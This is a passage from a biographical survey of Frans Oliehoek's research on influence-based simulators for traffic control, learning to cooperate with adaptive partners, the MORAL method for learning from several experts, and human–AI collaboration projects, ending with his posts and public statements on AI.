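Because the predictor learned from random actions before planning began, it could be wrong in situations that a sensible planner reaches but random actions seldom produce. *Online Planning in POMDPs with Self-Improving Simulators* (He, Suau and colleagues, 2022) therefore trained the predictor while the planner was in use. The program has both simulators from the start and chooses one for each simulation. Whenever it chooses the full simulator, it checks how accurate the predictor is in the current situation and saves the results as training data. As the predictor improves, the program uses the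 fast simulator more often.

The user decides how much accuracy to give up for speed. In the chair game, with 1/64 of a second per decision, suitable settings led to better results than the full simulator alone. With a setting that strongly favoured speed, the program relied on the untrained predictor too early and needed 20 episodes to overtake the baseline. In the traffic problem, predictors trained on data collected during planning led to better decisions than predictors trained on much more data from random actions.

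### Training one light, then a hundred

Reinforcement learning often takes millions of simulated steps, so a faster simulator can save a lot of time. In *Influence-Augmented Local Simulators*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) trained a program to control one junction in a grid of 25, with a reward based on the average speed of the cars there. The other lights used sensors and a policy that other researchers had carefully tuned. For comparison, they also trained the program in a simulator of the whole grid and in a local simulator with an untrained predictor. They tested every policy in the full simulator.

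If every light learns at once, each can have its own local simulator, and the simulators can run in parallel. But the other lights' policies are then no longer fixed, so each junction's predictor becomes a little out of date whenever the other lights learn something. In *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems*, Suau, He and colleagues (2022) retrained the predictors only occasionally, with new data from the full simulator. They argued that this is often sufficient, because different policies elsewhere can have the same influence on a junction, and a small change in influence may not change the best policy.

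| | One learner | Many learners |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network | 25 junctions, one of them learning | 4, 25, 49 or 100 junctions, all learning |
| Length of training | 2 million steps | 4 million steps |
| Baseline | same learning algorithm in a full simulator | same learning algorithm in a full simulator |
| Training time | about a third of the baseline's | under 6 hours for 100 junctions; over 10 days for the baseline |
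| Performance | equal to the baseline | better than the baseline |

The figure of ten days is an estimate, because the computer cluster stopped every run after a week. With 100 junctions, the baseline therefore had less training than the new method, so comparing their performance at that size is unfair. The results for four junctions are better evidence, because both methods completed all 4 million steps. In those runs, the lights that learned in the full simulator often got stuck with poor policies.

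Suau and colleagues suggested that out-of-date predictors might help. When all the lights learn in one simulator, each keeps adapting to the temporary mistakes of the others. In a local simulator, the incoming traffic follows the same pattern until its predictor is next updated, so the light can learn from stable conditions. A test with 25 learners partly supported this. In the warehouse problem, training the predictors once at the start was enough, and retraining them every 100,000 steps made the results worse. But in the traffic problem, the predictors needed retraining at least every million steps.

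A good predictor also mattered more in some tests than in others. The untrained predictor led to much worse policies in the traffic test with one learner, but to reasonably good ones in a similar test with a warehouse robot, because the robot could still learn the basics of collecting items.

### The promise and the final report

According to the project's final report, CORDIS's *Influence-based Decision-making in Uncertain Environments*, the team achieved its aims "to a large extent" and produced 42 papers, 23 of them in leading venues for artificial intelligence and machine learning.

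The team found a principled way to connect one junction to the rest of a city, and it greatly reduced the time needed for planning and learning. It is harder to assess whether they achieved the near-optimal control originally promised. The main experiments compared the new methods with particular baselines, so they do not show how close the policies for large networks came to the optimum. The loss bounds do not show this either, because nobody can compute them at that scale. In the largest experiment, each light tried to maximize the speed of cars at its own junction, which may not be best for the whole city.

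The evidence for traffic control comes from simulation, as Oliehoek had planned, and the largest network had 100 junctions. The local simulators also require a working simulator of the whole network and someone who knows which outside variables matter. According to the final report, the team avoided the second requirement in 2019 with InfluenceNet, a neural network that used the ideas behind influence-based abstraction without anyone specifying those variables.

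The project team also found a counterexample in which the usual theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning with a model learned from experience no longer hold when the model is abstract. They established other guarantees with a different kind of proof.

### Later work and bad habits

Work on influence continued after the grant ended. In 2025, Congeduti, Roberto Rocchetta and Oliehoek published *Influence Learning in Complex Systems* in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, according to Oliehoek's publication list.

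In the work on local simulators, a predictor that learns from the results of one policy may pick up a pattern that disappears when the policy changes. To avoid this in the traffic test, Suau and colleagues hid the colours of the lights from the predictor. Suau's best-known later paper, *Bad Habits: Policy Confounding and Out-of-Trajectory Generalization in RL* (2024), written with Spaan and Oliehoek, is about how an agent can make the same mistake when it learns a policy. The first Reinforcement Learning Conference gave it an outstanding-paper award for its contribution to scientific understanding of the field.

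Suppose a robot sees a green or purple sign at the start of a wide corridor. Green means the reward is behind the left door at the far end, and purple means the right door. While learning, the robot starts to walk along the left wall after a green sign and along the right wall after a purple one. Its position now predicts the correct door as well as the colour does, so it can forget the colour and choose the nearer door. This works every time, but only because of how the robot itself walks. If an obstacle forces it to the other wall, it will choose the wrong door.

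## Human–AI cooperation, the professorship and public statements, 2020–2026

Alongside the European grant, Oliehoek took part in Hybrid Intelligence, a Dutch project on how people and AI systems can work together. The project received €19.0 million in August 2019, according to the University of Groningen (2019). The money came from Gravitation, a programme in which NWO selects large research projects for the education ministry. Frank van Harmelen of VU Amsterdam leads the project, which began with six universities and runs from 2019 to 2029 (University of Twente, *Hybrid Intelligence*). Halfway through, van Harmelen counted about 50 faculty members and 50 posts for doctoral students and postdocs in two hiring rounds, with about 25 more to come.

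Hybrid intelligence combines human and machine intelligence so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. In Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019), Catholijn Jonker of TU Delft, one of the applicants, compared it to a sheepdog that makes a shepherd better at herding.

Oliehoek was one of 26 researchers who signed the project's research agenda. Akata, Balliet and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, divided the work into four challenges:

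- collaborative: how can AI systems work well with people?
- adaptive: how can they learn from people and adjust to them?
- responsible: how can designers make sure they behave ethically and within the law?
- explainable: how can people and AI systems explain their goals and plans to each other?

In the agenda, Akata and colleagues also warned that when an AI system matches human experts on a very narrow task, its users may trust it with tasks it cannot do, "with potentially catastrophic consequences". They wanted human experts to stay involved to prevent this. They also saw a conflict within the adaptive challenge, because a system that keeps changing is harder to keep safe and reliable.

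Adapting to a person is also difficult because nobody will repeat a task a million times so that a program can learn from it. In February 2026, Oliehoek and Jan-Willem van de Meent of the University of Amsterdam advertised a 13-month post at TU Delft, *Postdoc Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Learning to Collaborate with Humans*, to develop methods that adapt "based on very few data points". They plan to build in reasonable assumptions about people's goals and behaviour, for example from cognitive psychology, so that the program has less to learn. The project continues the Bayesian research that Oliehoek had begun with Amato and Katt.

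### Why a learner cannot cooperate with everyone

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, proved that a learner cannot do without such assumptions if it has to succeed with every partner in a very broad class. Robert Loftin was then a researcher at Delft, and Hybrid Intelligence funded part of the work.

In their setting, two players, Alice and Bob, play the same game for infinitely many rounds. In each round both choose an action, and a table gives Alice's payoff for every pair of actions. Alice knows the table and remembers all earlier rounds, but she does not know Bob's policy, which may depend on everything she has done.

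Alice does well if, in the long run, she earns as much as she would have earned with the best of a few simple policies, such as always choosing the same action. The shortfall is her adaptive regret:

regret = max_e V(e, φ) − V(π, φ)

Here φ is Bob's policy, π is Alice's, e is one of the simple policies, and V is Alice's average payoff per round. The usual definition of regret is based on what Alice could have earned against the actions Bob actually took, while adaptive regret takes into account that Bob would have acted differently if Alice had.

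Some partners make success impossible for a trivial reason. Suppose one version of Bob starts with action 1 but switches forever to a safe but mediocre action if Alice ever plays action 2. Another version starts with action 2 and switches if she ever plays action 1. Alice's first move spoils the game with one of them, and she cannot know which one she faces. Loftin and Oliehoek therefore considered only partners who forgive, which they called open-ended. With such a partner, whatever has happened so far, if Alice commits to one of the simple policies for good, her average payoff must eventually reach the value it would have had if she had followed that policy from the start.

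Forgiveness is not enough, because it has no deadline. The proof uses a game in which Alice earns 1 if both choose the same action and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are ten actions. For any learning algorithm Alice might use, Loftin and Oliehoek constructed a Bob who defeats it:

- If Alice's algorithm always settles on one action in the end, Bob chooses at random until she has almost certainly settled. From then on he would match her on one particular action, the one she was least likely to settle on, and he answers all others at random. Alice usually earns 0.1 per round and never finds out that another action would have earned 1.
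- If her algorithm never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she is likely to stay with her current action. He plays at random for that long and would match her only if she stayed longer. She hardly ever does, so she again earns about 0.1, although any action would have earned 1 if she had kept to it.

An algorithm may also leave it to chance whether it ever settles. By combining the two constructions, Loftin and Oliehoek found a lower limit that holds for every algorithm:

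regret ≥ ½ ((N − 2)/N − δ)²

N is the number of actions, and δ can be as small as one likes. The limit is about 0.32 per round with ten actions and approaches 0.5 as N grows.

This is a worst case, because the proof picks Bob based on Alice's algorithm, and few human colleagues would behave like him. The proof also has a gap, because against an algorithm that may or may not settle, Bob may have to predict something that no computer program can calculate. The paper leaves open whether some program can succeed with every open-ended partner that is itself a program.

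Still, ordinary learners cause a milder form of the same problem. In fictitious play, one of the oldest learning rules in game theory, a player gives the best reply to the mix of actions the other has chosen so far. If Alice has played action 1 for 1,000 rounds and then tries action 2, a Bob who learns this way will not follow until she has played it more than 1,000 times, so her trials must get longer as the game goes on. After a trial of 500 rounds, she would conclude that action 2 is worthless.

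One way to avoid the proof's conclusion is to assume that a trial of some fixed length always gives a reliable estimate, whatever came before. An algorithm from 2003 then guarantees Alice no regret, but the assumption rules out fictitious play with unlimited memory. Loftin and Oliehoek preferred to assume that Bob has sensible reasons for adapting. He might, for instance, use the simplest policy among those that are best given his beliefs about Alice. If he is sure that Alice will always play action 1, he would then play action 1 himself, since adding a threat would complicate his policy and gain him nothing. Or he might reason only a limited number of levels deep about what Alice thinks he will do.

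They did not prove that either assumption is enough, and left the search for suitable algorithms to later work. Loftin, Mustafa Mert Çelikok and Oliehoek published a workshop paper on models of rationality in 2023. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024), which cites the impossibility proof, is about partners who are "socially rational".

### Learning from people who disagree

In Loftin and Oliehoek's game, Alice knows the payoffs. An AI system that works for people often has to learn what they want, and they may want different things. Peschl, Oliehoek and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, proposed a method for this case. MORAL stands for Multi-Objective Reinforced Active Learning, and it works as follows:

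1. Record demonstrations from each expert separately. For each expert, use inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to a reward function that would explain it.
2. Add up these reward functions, giving each a weight. The right weights are unknown, so begin with a probability distribution over all the possible ones and train an agent on the average.
3. Show a person two examples of the agent's behaviour and ask which is better. The program looks for pairs where either answer would rule out many of the possible weights.
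4. Update the distribution by Bayes' rule, continue training with the new average weights, and ask again.

The update relies on a standard model of how people choose:

P(i preferred to j) = exp(w · r_i) / (exp(w · r_i) + exp(w · r_j))

Here r_i lists the total reward of example i according to each expert's reward function, and w is the list of weights. If one example has a weighted total of 3 and the other 2, the person picks the better one with probability 0.73. The model allows for mistakes, so a single odd answer does not rule out a set of weights.

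The main test used a simulated world of 16 by 16 squares. An agent had 50 steps to deliver packages, help people and clean dirty tiles, too few to do everything. It could also break vases by walking into them. One set of demonstrations came from an agent that helped people and the other from an agent that cleaned, and both agents avoided the vases. The researchers wrote the reward function for deliveries by hand, and it included nothing about the vases.

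A simulated judge then answered 25 questions, each time choosing the example whose ratio of deliveries, help and cleaning was closer to a target, such as 3:1:1. Peschl and colleagues repeated this for every ratio of the numbers 1 to 3, and most of the trained agents matched the target almost exactly. Agents that gave more weight to deliveries broke more vases, as one would expect from the handwritten reward.

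In another run, they left out the delivery reward and had the judge always prefer the example with more broken vases. The agent still broke fewer vases as training went on. The method can only change the balance between the experts' reward functions, and both experts had avoided the vases, so the judge could not teach the agent to break them. This protection disappears if one of the experts behaves badly.

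Peschl and colleagues also compared MORAL with an earlier method that learns a single reward function from comparisons alone. In a small burning building with six people to rescue, MORAL saved 5.76 of them on average after 25 questions and scored 40.1 for fighting the fire. The earlier method saved 5.62 and scored 12.3 after 1,000 questions. The difference in the number of questions overstates MORAL's advantage, because MORAL also had 50 demonstrations and a ready-made reward for fighting the fire.

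In these experiments, a program answered the questions instead of people. People's answers are less consistent, and when the researchers replaced a tenth of the program's answers with random ones, the agents matched the requested ratios much less closely. The method also needs one person, or one agreed set of answers, to choose the compromise between the experts.

*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) presents a method to help people check what a program has learned. The method shows an agent's behaviour beside an alternative, with the reward for each. *SHARPIE* (Aydın, Godin-Dubois and colleagues, 2025) describes a web platform for experiments in which people teach, direct or work with reinforcement learning agents.

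### Present posts

TU Delft promoted Oliehoek to Full Professor of Interactive Learning and Decision Making in 2025, and he announced the appointment on 16 July. Besides the professorship, Oliehoek lists these main posts:

- co-leader of the Sequential Decision Making group, with Matthijs Spaan, his colleague since the Amsterdam years;
- co-founder and director of the ELLIS Unit Delft;
- co-editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, for which he was previously an associate editor.

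Oliehoek co-directs the Delft unit of ELLIS, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems. ELLIS is a network of machine learning researchers that began in 2018, with local units at universities and research institutes across Europe. The Delft unit dates from 1 November 2019, according to ELLIS Unit Freiburg's *Unit Delft*. ELLIS reports that it was one of 17 founding units and is now the fourth largest, with more than 40 researchers from four faculties. Jens Kober was a co-director in 2025, and ELLIS names Holger Caesar as a co-director in 2026.

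He has also been a scientific director of the Mercury Machine Learning Lab, which TU Delft and the University of Amsterdam set up with the travel company Booking.com. CWI's *Bio of Dr. Frans A. Oliehoek*, written before his promotion, mentions this post. His own current biography does not, so he may no longer hold it, but neither page gives an end date.

### Public statements on AI

In February 2019, when programs were beating people at one game after another, Oliehoek doubted that the same methods would work outside games. In TU Delft's *Can computers improve themselves?* (2019), he pointed out that these methods needed "millions and millions of games" of training. If a robot used them in a real situation, he said, "it wouldn't necessarily work." His example of a problem still out of reach was making the best use of limited road space in a crowded city.

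Part of this doubt is now out of date. Driverless cars that rely on machine learning carry passengers through city traffic, and the introduction to a 2025 interview with Oliehoek named autonomous vehicles among the field's achievements. But developers train such cars largely on recorded and simulated driving, and Oliehoek's own traffic research has also relied on simulators. The doubt about learning on the spot, from little experience, remains more relevant. The 2026 job advertisement still gives the amount of experience that many reinforcement learning methods need as the obstacle to using them with people.

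Oliehoek's publication list includes a 2019 article in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* on why it is useful to teach AI to play games. In December 2022 he commented in the same newspaper on a program that played Stratego at the level of top players. Like poker, which he worked on early in his career, Stratego involves hidden information, since neither player can see what the other's pieces are.

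Geert-Jan Houben, who leads TU Delft's AI programme, interviewed Oliehoek and Kober for the university's *Bringing Machine Learning into the Real World* (2025), which myScience reposted. Oliehoek described a company's neural network that predicts how salt water enters canals. The network did well on the company's data, but he questioned whether it would still work if the climate changed or new infrastructure was built. He argued that models improve through repeated testing in real conditions.

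He took the same view of regulation. Responsible AI, he said, needs "an iterative process that allows for real-world testing", together with safeguards and attention to ethics. He wanted scientists to oversee how people use the technology in areas such as healthcare and traffic. His position lies between free experimentation and strict control, but he did not discuss a particular law or say what should happen when a test goes wrong. Searches found no statement by him on catastrophic risk from AI and no open letter with his signature.

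Oliehoek gave his inaugural lecture as a professor, "AI should Interact! (Because the world is not a static data set)", on 5 June 2026. It summarized his research and plans. On his home page, he explains why he thinks interaction matters. An agent needs a model of its world to make good decisions, but the world keeps changing, so no model will ever be perfect. The agent therefore has to act with a flawed model, track how uncertain its predictions are, and improve the model as it goes, even when learning something new means giving up some reward.

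His long-term aim is to build "a collaborative AI scientist". The home page does not describe what such a system would do, but the 2019 Hybrid Intelligence proposal contained a similar idea. It described programs that would work with scientists to analyse large numbers of publications, suggest new hypotheses and help design experiments to test them.
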